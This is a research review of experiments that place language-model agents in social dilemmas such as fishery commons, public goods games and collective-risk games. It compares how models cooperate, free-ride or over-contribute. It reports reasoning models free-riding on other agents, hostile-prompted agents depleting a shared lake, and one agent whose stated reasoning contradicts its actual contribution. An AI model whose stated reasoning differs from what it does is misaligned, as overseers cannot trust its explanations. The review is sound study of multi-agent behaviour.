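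The evidence that selfishness helped the smaller models in particular is weak. In the rich lake, the interaction between model and starting belief was far from significant (p = 0.449), so the apparent contrast with the larger models could easily be noise. Starting belief had a small overall effect there (p = 0.030). The next table shows the percentage of variation in survival time that each factor explains. The last row is the variation that the other three leave unexplained.

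| Source of variation | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| Which model the villagers run on | 6 | 28 |
| Starting beliefs | 2 | 2 |
| Model and starting beliefs in combination | 11 | 4 |
| Differences between runs of the same condition | about 80 | about 65 |

The choice of model mattered more than the starting beliefs in both lakes, and more than ten times as much in the rich one. But most of the variation was between runs with the same model, lake and mix of beliefs, so ten runs is a small sample.

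The policies that villagers proposed in the rich lake give some idea of how the models learned. The paper prints one series from DeepSeek-R1 and one from GPT-4o. Both begin by recommending full effort for everyone, saying this will keep the lake healthy. DeepSeek-R1's policy drops to an effort of 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o's goes to 0.9, then 0.8, and reaches 0.6 only at round 30. Gupta and colleagues describe GPT-4o's targets as "essentially unchanged", but in this sample they fall slowly.

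From round 30 on, the DeepSeek-R1 policies also call for supporting villagers with low payoffs, and later for a common pool to which everyone contributes according to ability. This altruistic idea would have suited a simulation that ends when any villager dies. But the villagers could only fish, impose fines, make proposals and vote, so they had no way to give each other fish and the policy could not have fed anyone.

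### Voting worked better than watching the neighbours

To find out what kept the villages going, Gupta and colleagues removed villagers' ability to vote, to see each other's success, or both, in simulations with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Villages with neither feature lasted 16.2 rounds on average, those where villagers could only see each other's success lasted 17.6, and those where they could only vote lasted 27.1. The paper doesn't report an average for the complete system, but its test statistics suggest that the 21.0 rounds it uses for comparison is the average over all four versions. If so, the complete system lasted about 23 rounds, and villages lasted longer with voting alone than with both features.

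A likely reason is that the richest villager in a given round is often overfishing. Copying that villager spreads overfishing, and the damage shows up only later. Voting doesn't have this bias. Villagers also learn from a vote roughly how much effort to expect from the others, which would help agents that had trouble coordinating.

Under voting alone, villages that started with selfish beliefs lasted longest, averaging 38.2 rounds across both lakes, against about 22 for villages with other starting beliefs. The selfish villages cared least about the lake, but they did well once they had a common rule and no one to envy. Voting alone did little for GPT-4o, whose villages lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models. A shared rule can't help much if its number is wrong, and GPT-4o was slow to correct the number.

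The researchers switched off punishment after round 15 for the rule-following villagers, whose lake then emptied faster. They didn't do the same in the language-model villages, so it remains unclear whether the fines helped or hurt the language models.

### Telling the fishermen who their friends are

Experimenters can also encourage goodwill by describing the agents' relationships instead of their principles. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept GovSim's rules but added a paragraph to each fisherman's prompt that scores the attitude between every pair. A score of 1 is the strongest positive attitude, such as kindness and affection, and −1 is hostility and resentment. One prompt says that John's attitude is 1 towards Kate and −1 towards Jack, that each feels about him as he does about them, and that he should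 take these attitudes into account in all his decisions. Other versions score trust, meaning how far an agent believes what another says, or influence, meaning how it responds to another's proposals.

The researchers ran groups of three and five copies of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, with five runs per condition. They combined GovSim's measures into a score out of 100, in which survival and avoiding overuse count for three-quarters, and the total catch and how equally it was divided count for the rest. In groups of three, all-friendly fishermen scored higher than all-hostile ones in 11 of 12 comparisons, and in ten of these the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero. With GPT-4.1, the friendly groups scored 81 to 82 points higher in each version. The exception was Qwen-3-32B with influence scores, where the friendly groups scored 21 points lower, with an interval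 from −52 to +16.

Hostility was clearly harmful, but the evidence that friendliness helped is much weaker. Five friendly copies of GPT-4.1 scored about the same as copies given the ordinary prompt, which doesn't mention relationships. Llama-3.3-70B gained in several conditions (by 41 points in one), while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B gained in some and lost in others. Even a statement that every relationship was neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons. A friendly paragraph in the prompt may therefore do little for a model that already manages the lake well, while a hostile one can ruin its management.

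The ruined lakes are hard to classify. Emptying the lake also hurts the hostile fisherman, so he may be acting out of spite, which is a value failure, or he may expect the others to overfish and want his share first. For GPT-4.1, the trust scores did as much damage as the attitude scores, although they concern only whether the others are believable. That fits the second explanation, but it would also fit a model that treats any −1 as a cue to play the villain.

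Friendliness also made agents agree more readily, which helps only when they agree on something true. Shen and colleagues had three open-weight models debate multiple-choice knowledge questions. When the influence scores went from all negative to all positive, the share of initial disagreements that ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer rose from 11 to 32 per cent. GovSim fishermen know the lake's growth rate, so they can easily check a proposal to take 10 tons each. If they didn't know it, friendly fishermen might agree on a bad cap as quickly as on a good one.

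### Why careful villagers starved

The altruists who starved beside Gupta and colleagues' rich lake misjudged it, much like the well-meaning skippers who thought that the lake refilled every month. But they erred in the opposite direction, acting as though the lake were more fragile than it was. On this reading, they starved because they reasoned badly, and a correct estimate of the lake would have saved them when kinder beliefs would not.

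The wording of the villagers' altruistic beliefs makes the results harder to interpret. "Preserve the lake for future generations" expresses concern for the fish and for people not yet born, but not for the nine neighbours who need to eat today. A villager who starved while following it may not have made a mistake. Several of the other altruistic beliefs combine a value with a factual assumption. For example, "Fish moderately to maintain the ecosystem" assumes that fishing harder would damage the ecosystem. This assumption is correct in the harsh lake, where the result is credited to the value, but wrong in the rich lake, where the result looks like evidence against altruism. "Fish aggressively to ensure your own survival" is decent advice when fish are plentiful and a single death ends the run.

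Still, the villagers did not need to know the growth rate to notice that they were starving. They knew their daily ration and could see their payoffs, and a payoff that shrinks every round is a clear reason to fish more. A villager who kept fishing too little either reasoned badly or noticed the problem and put the community's policy first, as one of the altruistic sentences instructs ("Follow the community guidelines strictly"). Gupta and colleagues did not test directly whether ignorance was the cause. They could have given altruistic villages the correct sustainable catch, much as the universalization sentence did in GovSim, where GPT-4o's groups responded by catching more fish. If the villagers then stopped starving, not knowing the growth rate was the cause.

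A pilot with newer models found similar self-denial. In *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026), groups of four agents drew materials from a shared store for eight periods. In one condition, each agent began with a reserve of 50 units and paid 20 per period to keep operating, so it had to draw at least 13.75 per period on average to survive. Although agents could request up to 36, 22 per cent of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents went insolvent, as did 25 per cent of the Llama 4 Maverick agents and 32 per cent of the Amazon Nova Pro agents. The Claude agents that failed had drawn 13.4 on average, just short of what they needed. The Nova agents raised their withdrawals over time, but too late.

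Nobody benefited from this restraint. Downes and colleagues warn that their program always granted requests in full and that the store never collapsed, so no agent's withdrawals could affect another. But the agents didn't know this. They had been told that the shared store could run out, so holding back was reasonable. Their mistake was to miscalculate their own needs, although the calculation was simple and they could check it every period against the displayed reserve. The researchers suggest that the agents were following a familiar script about cooperation instead of responding to the payoffs, but concede that the pilot can't rule out other explanations.

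Some 2026 models did manage a logistic resource without any appeal to altruism. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had agents share an energy reserve and showed them its expected regrowth before each decision. The group needed 11 units a round. When the reserve's peak regrowth was 13.75 or 11 units a round, all three model families kept it, on average, at or above the level where it regrows fastest. They overdrew it only when the group's needs exceeded its peak regrowth.

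## Game strategies written under instructions to be altruistic

The villagers in Gupta and colleagues' simulation could revise their strategies every round. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead asked a model for a strategy once, had it turn the strategy into a Python program, and let the programs play one another without calling the model again. They wanted to model people who tell their AI assistants in general terms how to behave and then leave them to deal with other people's assistants. The method also makes large groups practical. These groups had between 4 and 256 agents, compared with five in GovSim.

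### From an adjective to a program

The prompt explains a game and asks the model to design a strategy that fits a single adjective. Four of the adjectives are prosocial (altruistic, benevolent, collective, prosocial) and four are selfish (individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested, selfish). Willis and colleagues left them undefined, as a real user probably would. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are among the smaller, cheaper models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For each model and each of three games, they collected 512 prosocial and 512 selfish strategies, or 9,216 programs in total. After every round, each program is told how many of the others cooperated, but not which ones, and it can't send messages.

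Players choose between two moves in each game. In the public goods game, a player keeps or contributes one unit and the pot doubles, so with four players each contribution returns half a unit to everyone. In the commons, four players share a stock of 16 units, and each takes either an eighth or a quarter of the current stock. If all four take an eighth, the remaining half grows back to 16. If all four take a quarter, nothing is left. In the collective-risk game, a player keeps or contributes one unit, and everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the players contributed.

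For the public goods game, the paper prints the program closest to each model's average. Claude's was written in response to the word "altruistic". It contributes in the first round and then whenever at least half of the others did so in the round before. If fewer did, it contributes with a probability that falls in steps to 25 per cent. GPT's was written in response to "benevolent". It also contributes in the first round, but after that only if at least half of the group contributed in the round before. If every member of a group used this program, one round in which fewer than half contributed would end contributions permanently, because no copy would contribute again until at least half of the group had.

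These programs are more reciprocal than altruistic. A contribution lowers the giver's payoff by half a unit and raises the other three players' combined payoff by 1.5 units. An agent that valued their payoffs as highly as its own would contribute regardless of what they did, unless withholding contributions would make them contribute more later. The programs' reciprocity may be partly due to the prompt, which also asked for a strategy that was "adaptive and robust to a wide range of opponent behaviours".

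### What the instruction changed

Willis and colleagues tested each program against every sequence of moves that three opponents could make in a seven-round game. The table shows how often the programs cooperated, as a percentage.

| Model | Instruction | Public goods | Collective risk | Commons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prosocial | 68 | 79 | 51 |
| | Selfish | 8 | 19 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Prosocial | 39 | 70 | 33 |
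| | Selfish | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Prosocial | 67 | 91 | 67 |
| | Selfish | 9 | 24 | 15 |

The prosocial words raised cooperation for every model in every game, but the programs differed from word to word. In the public goods and collective-risk games, the programs written under "altruistic" were least like the selfish ones, and those written under "collective" were most like them. In the commons, all three models' "collective" programs were more like the selfish programs than like those written under the other three prosocial words.

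The rates are easy to misread because they include histories that a prosocial group would rarely meet, such as one in which nobody else ever cooperates. They also give the most weight to the last round, which has the most possible histories. In the commons, this counts against taking as much as possible in the last round, which even a perfect altruist would do because nobody can use what remains in the stock afterwards. In the public goods game, however, keeping one's unit in the last round does hurt the group. Among the prosocial programs, only Gemini's had a strong tendency to defect at the end, and they had it in both games.

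### A commons that 64 prosocial programs ran down

Willis and colleagues then let the programs play in groups with every possible mix of prosocial and selfish members. They measured welfare efficiency, the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

In the commons, groups made up entirely of prosocial programs written by Claude or GPT were highly efficient at every size. Gemini's programs did well in groups of four, whatever the mix. In groups of 64, they reached only 50 per cent efficiency even when every program was prosocial.

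A nearly empty stock recovers only if more than two-thirds of the players take the smaller amount. If a share *c* of them do, the group leaves *c*/2 of the stock, which then triples to about 3*c*/2 of what the round started with. A group in which 60 per cent of the players always take the smaller amount would still exhaust the stock.

Gemini's prosocial programs were the least cooperative in all three games. In the public goods game, they behaved most like a rule that cooperates only if all three opponents cooperated in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to a rule that requires only one to have cooperated. Requiring everyone to cooperate is much riskier in a large group. If each of the other players independently cooperates 99 per cent of the time, all of them cooperate in 97 per cent of rounds when there are three, but in only 53 per cent when there are 63. This may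 have contributed to the poor results in the commons, though the programs there responded mainly to the size of the stock, and Willis and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

### Four altruists where two would do

The collective-risk game most clearly shows the difference between goodwill and good results. For example, suppose four players each hold one unit, and at least two must pay theirs to meet the group's target. If exactly two pay, all four receive 2 units and the two who didn't pay also keep their own, for a total of 10. If all four pay, the total is only 8, because the two extra payments add nothing. If only one pays, the group misses the target and the total is 3, the worst possible outcome, compared with 4 if nobody pays.

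Four unconditional altruists reach (8 − 3)/(10 − 3), or about 71 per cent of the attainable range, and large groups reach close to 75 per cent. This is over-cooperation, and more goodwill can't correct it because every player already gives as much as the rules allow.

What should an altruist do instead? The answer depends on the other three players:

| Others who pay | Group total if the agent keeps its unit | Group total if the agent pays |
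|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 |

Paying helps the group only if exactly one other player pays. In that case a selfish player also gains by paying, ending up with 2 units instead of 1. The altruist should pay if it puts the probability of this case above one in eight, while a selfish player needs it to be above one in two, so both need to predict what the others will do. If the other three are certain to pay, the altruist should keep its unit, but if all four players expect this and keep their units, nobody pays.

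No fixed rule avoids this. The group's total is 8 if everyone pays and 4 if no one does. If each player decides by a fair coin toss, the expected total is 7.5, which is worse than everyone paying, because the group too often ends up with one payer or none. If each pays with a probability of three-quarters, the expected total is about 8.6, or 80 per cent of the range. That is almost exactly the most that four identical players can get in a single round without some way of telling themselves apart.

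When the game is repeated, a program could also choose at random until exactly two players have paid, then repeat its last move for the rest of the game. But this works only if the other programs also stop changing their moves, and the same two players then pay every time. Taking turns is fairer but requires everyone to know the rota. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-5 Mini wrote programs that assumed a rota, such as players in even positions paying in even rounds, although the prompt ruled out prior agreements. The other programs didn't know the rota, and the programs that did typically punished anyone who missed a turn by no longer paying. GPT-5 Mini's groups of 16 or more did extremely badly.

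The problem disappears if one program controls all the players and can tell them apart. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a language model writes a single program that every agent runs. The program receives each agent's number as an input, so it can give agents different jobs, such as cleaning. In the collective-risk game, a program like this could assign players 1 and 2 to odd rounds and players 3 and 4 to even rounds with a single line of code. The group would then earn 10 every time without any change to the players' values.

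The programs in Willis and colleagues' study did best in this game when only about half of the group was prosocial and the rest had been told to be selfish. Claude's groups already did well with about 40 per cent prosocial members, GPT's with about 45 per cent and Gemini's with about 50 per cent. Beyond that, adding prosocial members lowered the group's total payoff.

### Copying whoever earns more

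Willis and colleagues also simulated users switching assistants according to results. Each simulated user starts with one of the three models and a prosocial or selfish instruction, plays several games per generation, and tends to copy the model and instruction of a randomly chosen user who earned more. After 2,000 generations in groups of 64, only 9 to 19 per cent of users still gave a prosocial instruction, and welfare efficiency was 4 per cent in the public goods game, 23 per cent in the collective-risk game and 15 per cent in the commons. The collective-risk figure is slightly below the 24 per cent that a group of 64 would get if nobody contributed, so the few remaining contributions were wasted. Groups of four reached 65, 57 and 91 per cent respectively. Over-cooperation may speed up the decline, because when a group has more contributors than it needs, a member who stops contributing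 earns more without putting the target at risk.

### What fixed programs leave out

The players in these games have only two moves, so a player in the collective-risk game can't contribute half a unit, although four half-units would reach the same total as two whole ones and divide the burden equally. Players also can't talk, which is how agents in GovSim agreed on a limit. The models wrote their strategies at a low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have produced better rules for breaking ties. Because a program can't be rewritten during play, a rule that suits the group badly stays in force until the game ends. A model deciding round by round might notice such a problem, though Gupta and colleagues' altruistic villagers sometimes starved without noticing.

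The results are therefore better evidence of how a model describes an altruistic strategy than of how an altruistic agent would behave. The cooperation rates also come only from groups of four. According to City St George's, University of London, a 2026 study of groups of language-model agents found that behaviour can change qualitatively as groups grow. That study used a coordination task rather than a social dilemma.

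### Paying a fair share whatever the stakes

Agents that make a new decision each round can also over-cooperate. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used the rules of Milinski's experiment, in which six players start with 40 units each and have a joint target of 120 after ten rounds. The researchers varied the probability of loss from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20 (the last two without extended reasoning). They ran ten games per condition, 3,950 in all.

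The standard prompt gives the agents no prosocial instruction and doesn't tell them what to want, so the experiment tests their default character. However, its wording favors paying into the fund. It calls the fund a "climate account", says that the group must reach the target, and mentions twice that this takes an average of 2 units per player per round.

Whether paying makes sense depends on the risk of the loss. If everyone pays an equal share, each player keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 units only if the loss doesn't happen. When the risk is below 50 per cent, the group does better on average by paying nothing. At 10 per cent, each player can expect 36 units instead of 20. The table shows how much the models paid in groups of six copies of the same model. The last two columns cover all eleven risk levels, and the final one gives the share of the best attainable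 payoff that the group failed to earn.

| Model | Units paid at 0% risk | At 10% | At 90% | Games reaching the target (%) | Payoff lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70 | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2 | 57 |
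| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100 | 80 |

Four of the five models paid nearly the same amount at every positive risk. A very cautious player might do this to remove even a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. But four models also paid when the risk was zero and the money protected nobody. Neither caution nor kindness explains that, since the payment made the agent poorer without making anyone else richer.

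Grok 4.20 and Gemini both reached the target in every game, but Gemini's players kept 20 units each on average and Grok's kept 5. A benchmark that counted only successes would rate the two models equally. Grok's groups usually reached the 120-unit target by the seventh round, and each player then contributed another 13 units on average. Qwen3-235B's players contributed 2 units in almost every one of the first nine rounds, but 95 per cent of them contributed nothing in the last. Its groups reached the target in only 2 of 110 games, although all 110 would have succeeded if each player had repeated its ninth-round contribution in the last round.

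The models could usually work out when paying was worthwhile. In some of the games, Huynh and colleagues asked one player, in separate calls that had no effect on play, whether it would earn more on average by paying its share and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 per cent. Their answers changed with the risk as they should, but the same players paid 20.1 units on average at a risk of 10 per cent and 20.3 at 90 per cent. Similarly, in GovSim, Llama-3-70B could calculate a sustainable number of sheep but didn't send out that number.

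At zero risk, telling the players that only their own final cash mattered cut Claude's payments from 20.9 units to 0.3, Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4 and Qwen's from 18.0 to 4.8, while Grok still paid 36.7. Removing the climate story and the words about what the group must achieve, without stating a goal, changed payments much less. So at least Claude and Gemini could recognise a pointless payment once they knew their goal. At a risk of 10 per cent, however, both still paid about 20 units. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from low payments at low risk (7.7 units) to a full share at high risk (20.1).

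Huynh and colleagues didn't test the most important instruction here, to maximise the whole group's cash. If the models had then stopped paying at zero risk, the waste would have come from an unclear goal. If they had continued, the waste would have come from a reasoning failure, in which altruistic agents don't check whether their payments help anyone.

### Partners who don't pay their share

The same study placed single models with five scripted players. In some games the scripted players always paid 4 units a round, so the group would reach the target without the model. In others they never paid, so the target was out of reach. The model's payments were wasted in both cases, yet no model kept all of its money. Some early payments may have been a reasonable way to learn how the other players behaved, but that can't justify payments made after the outcome was settled. With the players who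 always paid 4, Grok wasted 16.2 units a game on these later payments and Qwen 8.1, while the other three models wasted at most 1.1. The models were not shown the running total, so some of this waste may be due to addition errors.

Huynh and colleagues also count paying a fair share as a mistake when the other five players always pay theirs and the risk of loss is below 50 per cent. This is correct for an agent that cares only about its own money. An agent that values everyone's money equally should pay at any risk above about 14 per cent, because paying 20 units leaves the group with 120 in total, while paying nothing leaves it with 140 times the probability that no loss occurs. A model that paid its share at a risk of 30 per cent was therefore behaving as an altruist should, although the study's benchmark scores this as a failure to adapt.

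Gemini's players almost always contributed exactly 2 units a round, which brings the fund to exactly the target of 120. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six with a Qwen player, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. It usually failed because Qwen skipped its last contribution. Groups of Claude or Grok players contributed more than they needed to, so they could still reach the target with a Qwen player. In a group of identical Gemini players, the extra contributions would have been wasted, so the right amount of generosity again depended on who else was playing.

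The two studies largely agree that cooperative agents do badly because they follow a rule that doesn't take enough account of the situation, and so give more than is useful. But coordination is harder in Willis and colleagues' version, where contributions from half the players are enough to reach the target and nobody can give a smaller amount. Huynh and colleagues' players could all give 2 units a round, an obvious equal split that the prompt also suggested. Gemini's groups almost always chose this split, even when the researchers removed the suggestion.

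## Reasoning models that free-ride on a public good

Most of Huynh and colleagues' models contributed more to a shared fund than was useful. In other public goods experiments, reasoning models often free-ride by contributing too little. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found this even in a game where players could punish free-riders. The result is surprising because better reasoners had sustained GovSim's lake for longer.

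### Seven players and two groups

Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chooses one of two groups. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's project. The program multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the group's members, regardless of how much each member contributed.

Members of one group cannot reward or punish each other. Members of the other, the sanctioning group, see what everyone contributed and get 20 extra tokens, which they can keep or spend on rewarding and punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes three from the recipient. Agents in the group without sanctions apparently get the extra 20 tokens too, since they earn 40 in the printed logs in rounds when nobody there contributed.

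The agents can't talk to each other. They see what every player did in recent rounds, but the program reshuffles the players' numbers each time, so no agent can recognise a particular free-rider. The prompt gives the agents no goal.

Suppose all seven join the sanctioning group and nobody spends anything on sanctions:

| Who contributes all 20 tokens | A contributor earns | A free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
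| All seven | 52 | |
| Six | 47.4 | 67.4 |
| One | 24.6 | 44.6 |
| Nobody | | 40 |

Each token an agent contributes returns 0.23 tokens to that agent and a total of 1.37 to the other six. An agent that cares only about its own tokens should therefore contribute nothing, and one that values another agent's token at more than about 0.56 of its own should contribute everything.

Punishment can make free-riding unprofitable at little cost. A lone free-rider gains 15.4 tokens compared with contributing, but loses 18 if each of the other six players spends one token on punishment. However, each of the six would prefer to leave the punishing to the other five, which creates a second social dilemma.

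The design comes from an experiment with people in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006), by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. Participants increasingly moved to the sanctioning group, even those who initially preferred to avoid it.

### What the models paid

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared conventional models, which answer without extended reasoning, with OpenAI's early reasoning models. They ran o3-mini at three settings that control how long it reasons. In the table, an agent is free-riding in a round if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

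| Players | Average contribution | Rounds in the sanctioning group (%) | Free-riding (%) | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93 (final rounds) | near 0 (final rounds) | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
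| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every conventional one. But all the reasoning models come from one developer, and the table doesn't show that models contribute less when they reason more. o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning setting, although it also free-rode most at the high setting.

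Earnings fit the paper's account less well than contributions do. The paper reports that the conventional models consistently earned more, but GPT-4o-mini earned less than three of the five reasoning configurations. The likely cause is punishment. Rewards only move tokens between agents, whereas each punishment token destroys four, the one spent and the three taken away. Given what it contributed, o3-mini at its high setting would have averaged 47.5 tokens a round without punishment. It averaged 37, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

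Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four patterns:

- The conventional models were *increasingly cooperative*. They started with moderate contributions and raised them, and most settled in the sanctioning group.
- *Increasingly defecting* describes o1-mini, whose contributions fell towards zero as its agents left the sanctioning group.
- The low and medium settings of o3-mini showed *no change*. Most agents paid about 10 tokens in every round.
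- *Unstable* describes o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, which swung between paying and free-riding.

The researchers could afford to run each of the two unstable models only once. They ran every other model five times and averaged the results, which would hide swings that happened at different times in different runs. Instability may therefore be more common than the sorting suggests.

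People in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1. All the models preferred rewards, and GPT-4o never punished anyone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether such models understand deterrence. But Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had no free-riders to deter, so their low punishment rates are weak evidence of how they would respond to one.

### Reasons for paying and for not paying

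The agents had to explain each decision, and the researchers had GPT-4o sort each explanation into one or more of 15 kinds. These are the percentages for the decision of how much to contribute.

| Reason given | Increasingly cooperative models | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging cooperation | 91.5 | 28.1 |
| Raising its own payoff | 84.5 | 50.7 |
| Game theory (such as the best reply to selfish players) | 3.6 | 35.9 |
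| Benefiting from others' payments without paying | 0.1 | 28.3 |
| Fairness or ethics | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Both kinds of agent almost never gave a moral reason for their contributions, and the cooperative models mentioned their own payoff more often than o1-mini did. A Llama-3.3-70B agent contributed everything to increase the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". Taken literally, this is a mistake, because the agent gets back less than a quarter of each token it contributes, and a model that does the arithmetic correctly would not have this reason to contribute. The agent could still be right if a large contribution encourages the others to contribute more or to send rewards, which it also mentions. So some of the cooperation may have come from bad arithmetic or a hope of favours in return, rather than from concern for the group.

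One o1-mini agent's history suggests that early events also mattered. In round 1 it joined the sanctioning group to encourage higher contributions, and paid 10 tokens. A Llama agent did the same for nearly the same reason. But the other members punished o1-mini so heavily that it reported a payoff of about −10.7 tokens. It then moved to the other group, which it might not have done if the punishment had been lighter, and contributed nothing. It was still free-riding in round 10, and by then it was pointing out that the others there paid almost nothing too.

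An agent's actions can also contradict its stated reasoning. In the last round, one o1-preview agent explained why it should contribute all 20 tokens, then contributed 10.

### Adding reasoning to the same model

o1-mini and Llama differ in developer, training data and size as well as in reasoning. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. They gave GPT-4o a single round of a four-player public goods game, in which each player either keeps 100 points or puts them into a pot that is doubled. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Contributions fell steeply when it had to write out five or six reasoning steps first, and with 15 steps it contributed only a third of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by a similar amount.

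They also compared four pairs of models, each made up of a conventional model and a reasoning model from the same developer. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed to the pot, and how much it gave away in a dictator game, in which one player decides how to split 100 points with a partner who has no points and no say in the split.

| Conventional model → reasoning counterpart | Contributed to the pot | Points given in the dictator game |
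|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 49.6 → 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 47.3 → 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23 → 0 | 48.8 → 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking | 99 → 93 | 41.0 → 32.1 |

The Claude pair best isolates the effect of reasoning, because extended thinking is a setting on the same model. Turning it on made little difference to the shared pot. The other three pairs may differ in more than reasoning.

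In a further test, groups of four played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points, close to the 4,000 that full contribution would add, while all-o1 groups gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o then contributed less and less. Groups with two of each ended up contributing less than half the time.

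### Does reasoning uncover weak values?

One interpretation is that the free-riding is a value failure that reasoning exposes, because conventional models are generous out of habit and care little about the other players. The dictator game gives this some support. Giving in that game earns nothing back and doesn't depend on anyone else's choice, so it measures concern for the other player fairly directly, and all four models gave less when they reasoned.

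In the dictator game, o1 gave away 42 of its 100 points on average and kept everything in only 16 per cent of trials, whereas a selfish player would keep all 100. It contributed to the pot just 20 per cent of the time, even though contributions to the pot double and gifts in the dictator game do not. If o1 simply cared little about others, it should have given little in both games.

A concern for equality, combined with low expectations of what others will contribute, would explain the difference. The partner in the dictator game starts with nothing, so an agent that prefers equal outcomes shares. In the public goods game everyone starts with 100 points, and an agent that expects the others to keep theirs would fall behind by contributing. That would make the free-riding partly a coordination failure. This explanation also fits o1's higher contributions when it played alongside GPT-4o, since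 an agent that cared about neither the other players nor future rounds would not have changed its behavior.

The evidence on o1-mini is less favourable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the multiplier in their game. Raising it from 1.6 to 2.5 makes contributing far better for the group, and worthwhile for any agent that values others' tokens at least 0.3 times as much as its own. Yet o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4. At a multiplier of 1.2, it gave 4.0. The two altered versions had one run each, but o1-mini showed no sign of weighing the benefit to others against the cost to itself.

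### Playing to win

A model might also care about others but assume that its task is to score as many points as it can, just as a chess player can take a friend's queen without being unkind. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't give the agents a goal, but they told each one to reason deeply about "the best strategy to follow" and showed it its accumulated payoff. The sample history in the paper also lists the agent's rank in each round. A lone free-rider always ranks first, even when the whole group is worse off.

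Li and Shirado similarly suggest that reasoning models may have inherited an outlook from poker, where one player's gain is always another's loss, because researchers developed reasoning techniques partly to beat people at the game. This is speculation, but one of their transcripts offers some support. GPT-4o broke its decision into five steps, the last of which was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although there was nothing about self-interest in the prompt.

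If the models free-rode because they were trying to win a game, describing the situation differently should change their behaviour. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote the game as a community project with "investments" instead of contributions, and o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent of rounds. But the new prompt also hinted at cooperation by inviting agents to think about the community's overall success, and the researchers ran it only once. Llama-3.3-70B contributed nearly everything under both versions.

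The 23-point drop in free-riding after a change of wording is hard to explain if o1-mini had considered the others' interests and dismissed them. Still, it free-rode in almost half of the rounds after the hint. Instructing a reasoning model to maximise the group's total would have distinguished a model that disregards the others' interests from one that has guessed the wrong goal, but neither team did this.

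### Too short-sighted even for itself

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) explicitly told the agents to maximise their own total score in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator earns nothing. This setup reveals little about the models' values, but it tests whether a reasoning model can serve its own interests.

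The partner was a script that chose its move at random, with odds that depended on the previous round. Generous scripts always cooperated after the agent had cooperated and sometimes forgave a defection. Extortionate ones cooperated just often enough to make it worth the agent's while to keep cooperating. From the odds listed in the paper, one can work out the agent's long-run score per round:

| Partner | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
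|---|---|---|
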